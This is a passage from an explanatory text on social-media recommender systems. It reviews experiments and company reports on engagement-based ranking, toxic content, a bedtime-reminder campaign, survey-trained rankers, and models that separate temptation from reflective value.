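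Neither switch had a significant effect on life satisfaction. For people who left the ranked feed, the published P value implies that any improvement was probably no larger than about 0.03 SD. Leaving Facebook entirely improved mood by about 0.06 SD. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that X's ranking was making its users much less satisfied with their lives. The ranking may still have shown them many posts they didn't want. Life satisfaction depends on so much else that a somewhat worse feed might not affect it.

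In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced personalized posts with random ones for about 2 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which removed the influence of the accounts they followed. Another 6 million users kept the usual ranking. Kalra calls the platform TipTop to protect its identity. Nobody had to volunteer, so the sample doesn't overrepresent people who like taking part in research.

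Over a month, the random feed reduced average time on the platform by 35%, or about five minutes a day among active users who watched Hindi content, but the number of posts viewed fell by only 14%. If both figures describe the same users, time per post fell by about a quarter (0.65 ÷ 0.86 = 0.76), so people were probably skipping more posts or leaving them sooner.

This is strong evidence that personalization increases use, but not that the added use was excessive. A feed of random posts removes both the cooking videos a user loves and the clips that keep her up too late, and losing either would shorten her sessions. Kalra concludes that users value personalization. That may well be true, but inferring it from a fall in use assumes that people use more of what is better for them, which is the point in question.

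The experiment is more informative about hateful content. Kalra counted political posts that a Google tool rated as toxic, focusing on attacks on India's Muslim minority. The random feed reduced views of such posts by 27% on average. Because a random feed gives everyone the same mixture, users who had previously seen the most saw about half as many, while those who had seen the fewest went from about 10 a month to 13.

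Users with the greatest previous exposure to toxic posts also cut their overall viewing the most, by 23%, and in a follow-up survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Treated users overall became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra reads this as a sign that users have fairly fixed tastes and look for what the feed no longer supplies. But a month may be too short to tell. In *Digital Addiction*, part of the effect of a three-week payment was still visible six weeks later, so a taste encouraged by years of ranking could easily outlast one month of random posts.

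### Demoting hostile posts

Replacing the whole ranking removes posts that people like as well as those they don't. A narrower experiment can remove only the kinds of posts that users are likely to reject. Hostile posts are a natural choice because the Twitter audit found that users wanted fewer of them than the ranker showed.

In one such test, researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) reports that people spent less time on the three services and saw fewer advertisements, and that their own posts became less toxic. They also moved some of their use to platforms where the extension didn't work. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content makes people curious, which increases engagement.

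This kind of curiosity is plausibly a temptation. Someone may click to find out why everyone is shouting at a stranger and later wish they had not. If much of the lost viewing was like this, users gave up little of value. But they did move to other platforms, perhaps because they missed the toxic posts or perhaps just to fill spare time.

A later experiment on X used a language model to detect posts that attacked political opponents or supported political violence, then moved them up the For You feed for some users and down for others. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants whose feeds had these posts moved down spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes.

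The most encouraging result comes from an eight-week trial on Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter (Northwestern University, 2026). During the 2024 presidential election, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 US users, all Democrats or Republicans, to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that made toxic posts and people who post constantly less prominent. The third feed cut users' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. Politically active Bluesky users may not be typical, but the result is what we would expect if hostile posts attract attention without adding much enjoyment.

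A company that judged feed changes by time spent would have rejected the cleaner feeds in the first two experiments, even if users were no worse off, so it is important to measure satisfaction separately, as the Bluesky researchers did.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people watching

In the studies discussed so far, researchers switched off, replaced or worked around the recommender. On a live service, the recommender also keeps learning from how people respond. Luo and colleagues studied what this learning can lead to when a platform asks its users to stop watching.

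The experiment ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the ranker added a small bonus to the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder. The campaign lasted about a week, and the researchers analyzed 200,000 users, half of them from the group eligible for the boost.

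The reminders reached 18.5% of the eligible group and 2.3% of the control group. Yet across the whole eligible group, including those who never saw a reminder, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

If the reminders alone caused the increase, late-night use among people who saw one because of the boost rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. The increase was probably smaller relative to their own habits, because the boost could only reach people who were on the app at that hour, and they probably already watched more at night than the average user.

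Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. A ranker gets little data about material it rarely shows. If it underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows her few celebrity videos and gets few responses to them, so its estimate stays low. The reminder broke this cycle by showing her a celebrity. Although the message asked her to put down the phone, the ranker registered that she watched to the end. This was evidence of an interest it had missed, and her later feed reflected it.

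The platform's records offer some support for this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group's feeds, anime 2.5% and sports 1.3%, while books took up a 2.4% smaller share and cars 1.8%. The categories that gained were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the experiment. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't affect, stayed the same, so users had not simply become fonder of the app.

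Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games did, which is odd if the ranker had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The researchers also argue that the ranker learned most about users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant.

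Human habit could also explain some of the persistence. In the weeks after the campaign, the increase in late-night use was between a quarter and a half of its first-week size, and in *Digital Addiction*, about a third of the payment's effect remained after it ended. So a week of staying up later may have made people more likely to do it again, regardless of what the ranker learned. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, not change the mix of categories. But if people prefer games and anime at 3 a.m. and books in the afternoon, more late-night viewing could change the mix even if the ranker discovered nothing. Habit also does not explain why use rose in the first week.

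The platform could separate the two explanations by running the campaign again and excluding the responses of a random half of the reminded users from the ranker's training data. If the lasting increase appears only in the other half, the ranker's learning is the cause.

### Reminders as training data

The problem is likely to extend beyond celebrity videos. In the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break helps because it has little appeal and gives the forward-looking self a chance to leave. The sleep reminder was a short, appealing video like the ones around it, and another followed automatically, so it interrupted very little. It also produced viewing data like any other item.

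An interruption that reduces use can also change what the ranker learns. Suppose a platform inserts a pause after thirty minutes and half its users stop watching. Those who stay are disproportionately the ones most tempted by the next video, and a ranker that trains on what happens after the pause will learn which videos keep people watching. Over time, it could learn to place those videos right after each pause. A two-week trial would show shorter sessions, and the platform might reasonably declare success before the ranker had adapted.

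Luo and colleagues therefore recommend judging such measures over longer periods and by their effects on the whole system. They also suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover interests their rankers have missed, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder. A company that learned from this experiment could run well-being campaigns to increase viewing.

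The study measured only behavior, so it can't rule out that some users were glad of the change. People normally benefit when videos better match their interests, and a night-shift worker might well have enjoyed the games videos. But the extra viewing was concentrated between 1 and 5 a.m., when many people would otherwise be asleep, and Ahmed and colleagues found that people regret their phone use more at night. The platform could have asked a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up.

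The platform could also have put the reminder outside the feed, on a screen that stops playback until the user decides whether to continue. It could then have excluded the user's response, and any viewing that followed, from the ranker's training data. This would stop the platform from treating staying up late as evidence that users want more videos, though they would be just as tempted to keep watching.

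## Retraining the ranker on survey answers

The bedtime reminders backfired at least partly because the ranker learned only from what people watched. Several large platforms now also train their rankers on survey answers. They ask a random sample of users one question about a video each user has just seen, and correct for some people being more likely to answer than others. They then train a small model to predict how any user would answer about any video, and add that prediction to the value formula.

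Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed something close to this in *The Inversion Problem*, but they wanted a survey that encourages people to think. A one-tap question between two clips gives people little chance to do that.

According to Fortune (2019), a YouTube spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through viewer surveys. In a 2021 post, YouTube said it asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime." A model predicts ratings for viewers who weren't asked, and engineers check its predictions against survey answers kept out of its training. The engineer who wrote the post cited his own late nights watching random videos as an example of why watch time wasn't enough. More recently, YouTube's Todd Beaupré told creators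 that surveys still feed into the company's measure of satisfaction, Search Engine Journal reports.

### Correcting for who answers

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a survey question on about 0.5% of video views and gets an answer less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days on average.

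The people who answer also aren't typical. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that users of a large recommender were more likely to respond when they were satisfied. Suppose a platform asks 2,000 people whether they liked a video:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 800 | 1,200 |
| Answered | 80 (10%) | 24 (2%) |
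| Positive answers | 60 (75%) | 6 (25%) |
| People each answer stands for | 10 | 50 |
| Positive answers after weighting | 600 | 300 |

The raw share of positive answers is 66 out of 104, or 63%. But heavy users gave most of the answers while making up only 40% of the people asked. The correction divides each answer by the chance of getting it, so a heavy user's answer counts 10 times (1 ÷ 0.10) and a light user's 50 times (1 ÷ 0.02). The weighted share is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%. A platform that used the raw figure would conclude that most people liked the video, when the majority probably didn't.

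A second model estimates each person's chance of answering a survey. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model at TikTok, where one of the best predictors is how many surveys the person has answered before. Weighting helped most among the quarter of users least likely to answer. For them, the satisfaction model's chance of correctly ranking a disliked video above another one rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

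The correction makes the estimate noisier. In the example, one light user changing her answer moves the result by 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval around 45% runs from about 34% to 56%. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier system tested at Kuaishou, limits this problem by setting a floor under the estimated chance of answering. With a floor of 5%, each light user's answer would count 20 times instead of 50. The estimate would be steadier, but the weighted share would rise from 45% to 56%, undoing more than half of the correction.

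Weighting also assumes that within each group, the people who don't answer resemble those who do. If only 15% of the light users who didn't answer would have been positive, the true share is 39%, but the data can't show this. The problem is especially worrying with compulsive use, because someone who goes from clip to clip without deciding to may be the least likely to stop for a question. People who have already quit the service don't get the question.

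### From a few answers to every video

Each day, Meta randomly selects a share of viewing sessions on Facebook Reels and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. After weighting the answers, engineers reduce the five points to two, match or no match, which makes the model simpler and less noisy but discards how strongly people felt.

A small model then learns to predict the answer. Its main inputs are the ranker's existing predictions of what the user will do, along with some new data about the user and the video. Meta modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the model during retrieval.

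How much the survey answers change the feed depends on their weight in the ranking score, so a company can collect excellent answers and still barely change what people see. The garden photograph and the sneer at cyclists from the earlier example scored 0.100 and 0.260 under X's August 2026 weights. Suppose X added a prediction of whether the user would be glad to have seen each post, and the prediction was 60% for the garden and 20% for the sneer. With a weight of 0.1, the sneer would still rank higher, by 0.28 to 0.16. The two posts would tie at a weight of 0.4, and the garden would rank higher at any weight above that.

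Li and colleagues warn that when one model learns from both behavior and surveys, the survey answers have little influence because there is so much more behavioral data. Their system therefore keeps a separate set of parameters that only survey answers can change. A further training step pushes the main ranker towards ordering pairs of videos as users' answers imply.

### What Meta's 48.3% measures

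Before it had this model, Meta guessed people's interests with a heuristic. Meta reports that the heuristic had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when it flagged a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, and its accuracy, the share of all its guesses that were right, was more than 70%. Social Media Today compared the heuristic's precision with the new model's accuracy, and reported that Meta's recommendations had gone from 48.3% to more than 70% aligned with users' true interests. However, the 48.3% covers only the videos that the heuristic flagged, not the whole feed.

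Meta also gives recall, the share of matching videos that each method found, which was 45.4% for the heuristic and 66.1% for the new model. With all three measures, one can work out how many of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. Both sets of figures give about 39%. For every 1,000 videos:

| | Old heuristic | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
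| Flagged as a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Not flagged, but the user called it a match | 215 | 133 |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The heuristic was worse than it sounds. Someone who answered "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time. The survey model is a real improvement, though it still misses a third of the matching videos. (The 39% depends on where Meta divided its five-point scale, so it doesn't mean that people disliked the other 61%.)

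Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. If these are relative changes and about 39 videos in 100 got high ratings before, roughly two more in 100 did afterwards. Meta's post doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test.

The 5.2% could mean that people found more to enjoy or that they found it harder to stop. The rise in ratings favors the first explanation, but the model was trained to predict answers to that same rating question, so asking a different question would be a better check.

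### When the inputs come from engagement

Predicted engagement can help predict survey answers even though it misled the original ranker, because training on the answers can change how the model uses it. If posts with many predicted replies and few predicted likes tend to get poor answers, the model can learn to count that combination against a post. This would help the woman who rebuts lies about her town.

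The model can't separate videos that look the same in its inputs. Suppose a piano lesson and a prank have the same predicted viewing time, likes and comments, but 70% of people are glad to have seen the lesson and only 30% are glad to have seen the prank. A model with no other information would predict 50% for both. Meta's extra data about users and videos should help with obvious cases like this one, but that data may misrepresent people's interests if it is based on what they watched. *CLEAR* (2026) presents a recommender that writes out the interests it has inferred so that users can correct them. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it.

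### Three questions about the same feed

The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compares three questions. The researchers ran a separate survey for each one, collecting answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Meta's surveys could appear after any video, including a skipped one, whereas Kuaishou asks people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of a video, which leaves out much of what they skip.

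The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount. They started with a model that used the person's past behavior, the content and some demographics, then added the answer to one question at a time.

| Question added to the model | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
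| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The question about interests, which Meta uses for Reels, added almost nothing. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that intention to return, which they call retentive relevance, is the better signal for a ranker.

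That follows if the goal is retention, meaning whether a user returns to the service on a later day. But it isn't surprising that people who say they will come back do so. The participants in *Digital Addiction* were also good at predicting their own habits, including ones they wanted to weaken. A woman who opens an app every morning at the bus stop, and wishes she didn't, could truthfully say she is very likely to return. Although the question mentions "posts like this", her answer may reflect her morning habit more than her opinion of the post.

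"Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to measuring reflective value than "Does this match your interests?" because it prompts people to compare the video with whatever else they could have done. A chess video watched at midnight can match a man's interests perfectly even though he wishes he had not watched it. Answers to the question about time don't predict whether people come back. Someone who treats return as proof of value would therefore drop the question, but the result could equally mean that return is a poor measure of whether people's time was well spent. The result doesn't settle this, since the worth of one video may be too small to affect whether somebody comes back.

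The three questions overlap. The researchers averaged each person's answers within a content category and compared the averages. The intention to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "matches your interests". The correlation with "worth your time" was stronger for content such as learning and DIY (0.69 against 0.55), and the correlation with "matches your interests" was stronger for content such as celebrities and fashion (0.65 against 0.51). A feed built to bring people back would therefore be less reliable at choosing videos they thought worth their time when the videos were about celebrities.

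### A 14-day test

Bakhshi and colleagues built a model to predict people's intention to return, again partly from predicted engagement. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, the video gets a fixed boost. Below 38%, it gets a penalty that grows as the prediction falls. Videos in between keep their original score. They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would be ones people were unlikely to return for, leaving about 40% wrongly demoted.

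The experiment lasted 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. At that rate, someone who opens the app five times a day would make one extra visit in about 22 months. Reports fell by 1.36% and presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%. These drops are probably the most useful results for users, because reporting a video or pressing that button is a fairly clear sign that someone didn't want it. The published table lists only statistically significant changes and includes neither time spent nor survey answers, so it can't show whether people found more of their viewing worthwhile.

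An earlier version of Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) said the measure captured longer-term intentions. The published version still has "long-term user value" in its subtitle, but it says that predicting next-day return and running a two-week test don't establish longer-run effects on users, and that a question about one video misses the rest of the session. It also corrects the statistics. The earlier version reported a correlation of 0.63 with an interval of 0.71 to 0.75, which doesn't contain the estimate.

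### Retention as the judge

Even a good survey question can end up with little influence on the ranker, depending on how a company decides which changes to keep. Suppose a team tests ten ways of using "worth your time" answers, and all ten improve those answers. Five also raise retention, while the other five improve the answers more but lower retention. If the team keeps only the changes that raise retention, it will discard the five that improved users' answers most. Its published results will also suggest that satisfaction and retention always rise together.

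The companies' own reports show how heavily they rely on behavior to judge these models. Meta says every use of its Reels model that it tried and deployed improved retention. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues ran a seven-day test in two parts of the app, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. They took the gains in watch time and time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that. They also checked their survey's validity by confirming that satisfied users engaged more than usual with the same videos. Some agreement is reassuring, but the survey can correct the ranker only where answers differ from behavior, as when people watch a video to the end and are dissatisfied.

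Companies can reply that bad feeds also hurt retention. Yu and colleagues argue that a feed that relies too heavily on positive signals can disillusion people until they leave TikTok. The two-self model supports this argument up to a point, since the forward-looking self stays away once visits stop being worthwhile. A better feed also doesn't have to reduce viewing. YouTube reports that demoting salacious and tabloid content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. But companies can't count on this, because people spent less time on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the experiment that hid toxic posts there.

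Retention mostly detects feeds that have become worse for users than staying off the platform. The user in the two-self model returns both to the feed worth 5 to her and to the more moreish one worth 1, so retention doesn't distinguish them. Retention reacts even more slowly when people misjudge their own lapses, or when they stay because their friends do. Long experiments would help, and Yu and colleagues ran one at TikTok, where improvements to the survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%. But even a perfect measure of retention wouldn't distinguish wanting to come back from failing to stay away. Estimators built on a theory of temptation try to infer that difference from behavior, while a platform with a survey could ask people whether they would like to use the service less.

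All these results come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't rerun the tests. The companies could make the results more convincing by asking users the next day whether their time was well spent, and by announcing beforehand how much retention they would give up for better answers. YouTube accepted a similar loss in 2012, when it added watch time to its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value.

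## Separating temptation from value and letting users steer

A ranker trained on survey answers can learn which videos people are glad to have watched, but that helps little if people don't pick those videos when the feed offers them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck address this problem in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and sent it back unwatched after four months, but later watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

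### Why the most valuable item can be the wrong one to show

In their model, every item has a reflective value u and a temptation t for each user. When she chooses what to watch, she goes by a weighted average of the two:

choice score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × t

λ is the weight she gives to reflective value when choosing. She also has an outside option, something she could do away from the platform, with its own u and t. She takes whichever option has the highest score.

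Suppose λ is 0.3 and her outside option has u = 4 and t = 5, which gives it a score of 4.7. The platform can offer her one of three items:

| Item offered | u | t | Choice score | What she does | Value she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | Leaves | 4 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Watches | 3 |
| Science show | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | Watches | 6 |

If a recommender can show a user a prank clip, a science show or a lecture, it will show the prank clip if it ranks by what she is likely to pick and the lecture if it ranks by value. The science show is better for her than either, although it is neither the most valuable item nor the most tempting.

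If the platform offers all three, she picks the prank clip and gets 3. Without temptation, an extra recommendation does no harm because the user can ignore it. In this model, an extra recommendation can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough and bad enough. This means platforms can harm users by showing them varied items to learn their tastes, since a larger selection is more likely to include something like the prank clip.

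The best item also depends on what the user would otherwise do. On a long flight, her outside option might have u = 1 and t = 2, for a score of 1.7, so she would watch the lecture and get 9. For a student with an exam tomorrow, revision might have u = 10 and t = 1, for a score of 3.7. All three items would score higher than revision but leave the student worse off. The platform should then recommend nothing, or something dull enough that the student goes back to work. A company that sells advertising seems unlikely to do this willingly.

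A platform usually doesn't know what else a user could be doing, so it has to work with averages:

expected value = outside value + chance she takes the item × (item's u − outside value)

Suppose her alternatives are worth 4 on average, regardless of their choice scores, and those scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 1. She would accept a recommendation of the lecture 27% of the time and one of the science show 73% of the time, giving expected values of 5.37 and 5.45. With a standard deviation of 2, those chances become 38% and 62%, and the lecture has the higher expected value, 5.91 compared with 5.24. The right recommendation can therefore depend on how much her alternatives' choice scores vary from one evening to the next.

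Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform does best over many rounds by choosing the item with the highest expected value in each one, without planning ahead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has in a given round, and that her tastes are fixed. If watching a prank clip tonight made her want another tomorrow, the platform would have to plan ahead.

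### Estimating value and temptation from choices and ratings

A platform can't observe u or t directly, but it can observe choices and ratings, which mix the two in different proportions, as in the earlier example of feedback after use. If the weight on value is 0.3 in choices and 0.7 in ratings, the lecture's two scores are 4.1 and 6.9:

0.3u + 0.7t = 4.1

0.7u + 0.3t = 6.9

The only solution is u = 9 and t = 2, so two imperfect measurements are enough to recover both numbers.

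This works only if the weights are right. Suppose the platform treats ratings as a pure measure of value. The prank clip's rating score is (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 8) = 4.5, which is higher than the 4 she would get by leaving. The platform would conclude that the clip is good for her, when it makes her worse off by 1.

For a single item, any two different weights fit the data, so the estimator must learn them from patterns across many users and items. It assumes that a few features determine an item's value to a user, and a few others its temptation. It then adjusts all its estimates together until they reproduce people's ratings and give the options people chose higher scores than the ones they passed over. The platform can see that someone left but not what they did instead, so the estimator assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve. It also needs the average value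 of those options, which the authors suggest estimating from short surveys about people's time off the platform.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, comparing it with recommenders that used only value, temptation, ratings or clicks. Their method did best, even when it had to estimate everything from past choices and ratings. The simulations also showed a risk in ranking purely by value. When the platform's items were generally better for users than the alternatives but less tempting, the click-based recommender did better than the ones based on value or ratings, because it kept people from leaving for something worse. In the paper's example, a user would otherwise gamble online, so cat videos are an improvement and a science program is better still.

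For a test closer to real life, they used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which recommendations people saw, so they reconstructed plausible ones from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect MovieLens ratings, because people visit the site to rate films, not watch them. They estimated each film's temptation from the reconstructed choices, then simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again beat recommenders based on ratings and clicks.

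The test used real films and ratings, but the simulated viewers followed the paper's own model of how people choose, and the strategy had already been proved optimal for such viewers. The test therefore shows that the method can be run on real ratings, but not that it would make real viewers better off.

This estimator can still be accurate when use is compulsive. If a woman keeps choosing videos but rates them poorly, it can attribute her choices to temptation. It is less reliable if she never rates anything, or if she rates a clip while she still feels the temptation. It also suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than X, where showing someone a post nearly guarantees that they will read it.

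The paper compares its approach to libertarian paternalism, which steers people's choices without removing options, and suggests letting users choose at the start between its recommender and an engagement-based one. That would partly answer the objection to a platform that withholds tempting videos, though many people might want to change their choice when they feel tempted.

### Inferring value from return visits

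In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to use the timing of people's return visits instead of ratings. They start from the two-self model and assume that an impulsive session makes a quick return more likely but that this effect soon fades, while the effect of a worthwhile session lasts longer.

They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. A user has a base rate of visits, and every session adds to it:

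extra visits per day = a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁ × s) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂ × s)

Here s is the number of days since the session. The session triggers an average of a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and these effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, respectively. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw in the session.

The paper's simulations set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1. Take two sessions that each trigger 0.4 extra visits on average, one entirely through impulse and the other entirely through value:

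| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, impulse | Extra visits per day, value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

The timing of return visits distinguishes the two sessions, but the total number doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data, only one set of parameters fits the pattern of visits. On this view, people coming back sooner after long sessions could be a sign of impulse, though it looked reassuring earlier.

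The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds. It also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. Real feeds violate this second condition because they respond to recent activity. A platform could get around this by showing some users a partly random feed.

A more basic difficulty is that the mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the authors interpret the slow one as value. They say they don't model long-term addictive behavior, in which a person's visits may have little to do with their experience of the platform. Some compulsive returning wouldn't distort the estimates. If a woman opens the same app at the bus stop every morning, whatever it showed her the day before, her visits mostly raise the base rate, so no post gets credit for them.

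But if certain posts helped to form her habit, their effect on her visits could last for weeks, and the method would count that effect as value. The *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that habits can last that long. The method could also undervalue useful posts, such as a tutorial that helps someone fix a dripping tap but might give her no reason to come back for months.

The method has been shown to work only on simulated data, and it needs a lot of data. The researchers generated samples of 1,000 sessions each and used hundreds of samples to estimate one user's preferences. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take 100 days to produce one sample. The researchers suggest pooling users who behave alike, but some people with similar visiting patterns may be satisfied while others wish they could stop.

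### Anchoring value to a rare button press

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start with one behavior whose meaning is fairly clear, which they call an anchor, and use it to work out what other behaviors mean. They tried this on Twitter's recommended notifications. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

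As a simplified example, suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications that lead them to reply, then 10% of those notifications (0.2 ÷ 2) were unwanted and 90% were valued.

Clicks need more care, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. Suppose users press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click. Dividing by 2% gives an estimate that 70% were unwanted. But if people who have clicked press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value, the correct figure is 35%. The researchers had the same problem with real data. When they accounted for clicking and opening coming before pressing, the estimated chance that a clicked notification was valued rose from 32% to 65%.

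In the final model, the estimate was 77% for watching a video, 93% for replying and 95% for spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet. The model could also account for combinations of behavior, which a plain weighted sum can't do. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there (91%), but much weaker evidence if they were already using the app (64%).

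The method assumes that a press is the same evidence of value however the user came to make it, and that no other behavior depends on the press. That seems reasonable for a button people usually press last. The assumption used to set up the model is more doubtful. Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. This takes for granted that the existing recommender provides value before the method has tested whether it does.

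The method fails for people who return compulsively because anyone who doesn't press the button looks satisfied. If a woman opens every notification out of habit and never presses "See less often", the calculation gives 0 ÷ 4, so none of her notifications appear unwanted. The figure for replies is also hard to trust, because someone who answers a lie may be too busy rebutting it to press the button. A platform that runs a survey knows whom it asked and can correct for people who didn't answer, but it is much harder to tell why someone didn't press a button.

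The researchers judged their model mainly by whether it ranked behaviors in a plausible order. They suggest comparing its estimates with survey answers about what people value, which would show whether long viewing and angry replies deserve such high scores.

### Teaching the feed by refusing

People who know that a feed learns from their behavior can use that behavior to steer it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites earlier research in which users described liking other posts to see fewer of the ones they disliked. Shirali uses the extension of the two-self model mentioned earlier to work out when such efforts are worthwhile.

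In the earlier example of ten-minute and four-minute items, the user has to refuse more than 60% of the unwanted ones to change what the feed shows her. That is enough only if many users share her tastes. If most people like the items she is trying to avoid, the feed will start by showing them to everyone, and her best strategy is to refuse all of them until the feed can distinguish her from the majority.

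How far ahead she has to look depends on what the items are worth to her. Suppose a wanted item is worth 5 to her and an unwanted one 4.5. Each refusal costs her 4.5 now and gains her 0.5 on every later item, so it takes nine later items to break even. In Shirali's terms, she has to look more than 10 items ahead, counting the present one:

5 ÷ (5 − 4.5) = 10

If the unwanted item were worth only 2.5, she would have to look just 2 items ahead. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting items are almost as good as the ones she prefers, though she also loses less by giving up.

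A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier. She can press it to show that she doesn't want the items and still accept just under 40% of them. If the effort of pressing counts as a loss of 0.3, she loses 4.5 − (0.4 × 4.5) + 0.3 = 3 in each round of steering, which takes six later items to recover. She has to look 7 items ahead instead of 10. The effort helps make the signal believable, because people who like the items have no reason to press.

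Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform fully understands their strategies. Shirali also assumes that a user's forward-looking self decides whether to accept each item, which is a more serious problem for compulsive use. When autoplay starts the next video before a user decides, she has no chance to refuse it, so refusing items to teach the feed is likely to work worst for the people who most need it.

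Whether a real "not interested" button works as well as the one in the model depends on what the platform does with each press. The platform can easily hide the post, but the user presumably wants fewer posts like it. On X, a predicted press has a large negative weight, so the button should help if one press noticeably raises the predicted chance that the user will press it on similar posts. Otherwise, even a very large weight won't do much. Bakhshi and colleagues reported a fall in "not interested" presses, but this doesn't show how well pressing the button works, because the fall followed a change to the ranking model and not a change in how people used the button.

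A direct test would use pairs of new accounts that follow the same people and watch the same posts, with one account in each pair pressing the button on a chosen topic. The difference in how often that topic appears in the two accounts over the next few weeks would measure the button's effect. Researchers should also count how many presses it takes to have an effect, since few people will keep pressing a button that seems to do nothing.

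### Ranking by values the user chooses

Users could also tell the feed what to promote. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a system for X in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using the same list of 19 values as the study by Epstein and colleagues. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a slider for each value from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the system multiplies each score by the slider setting and adds the results.

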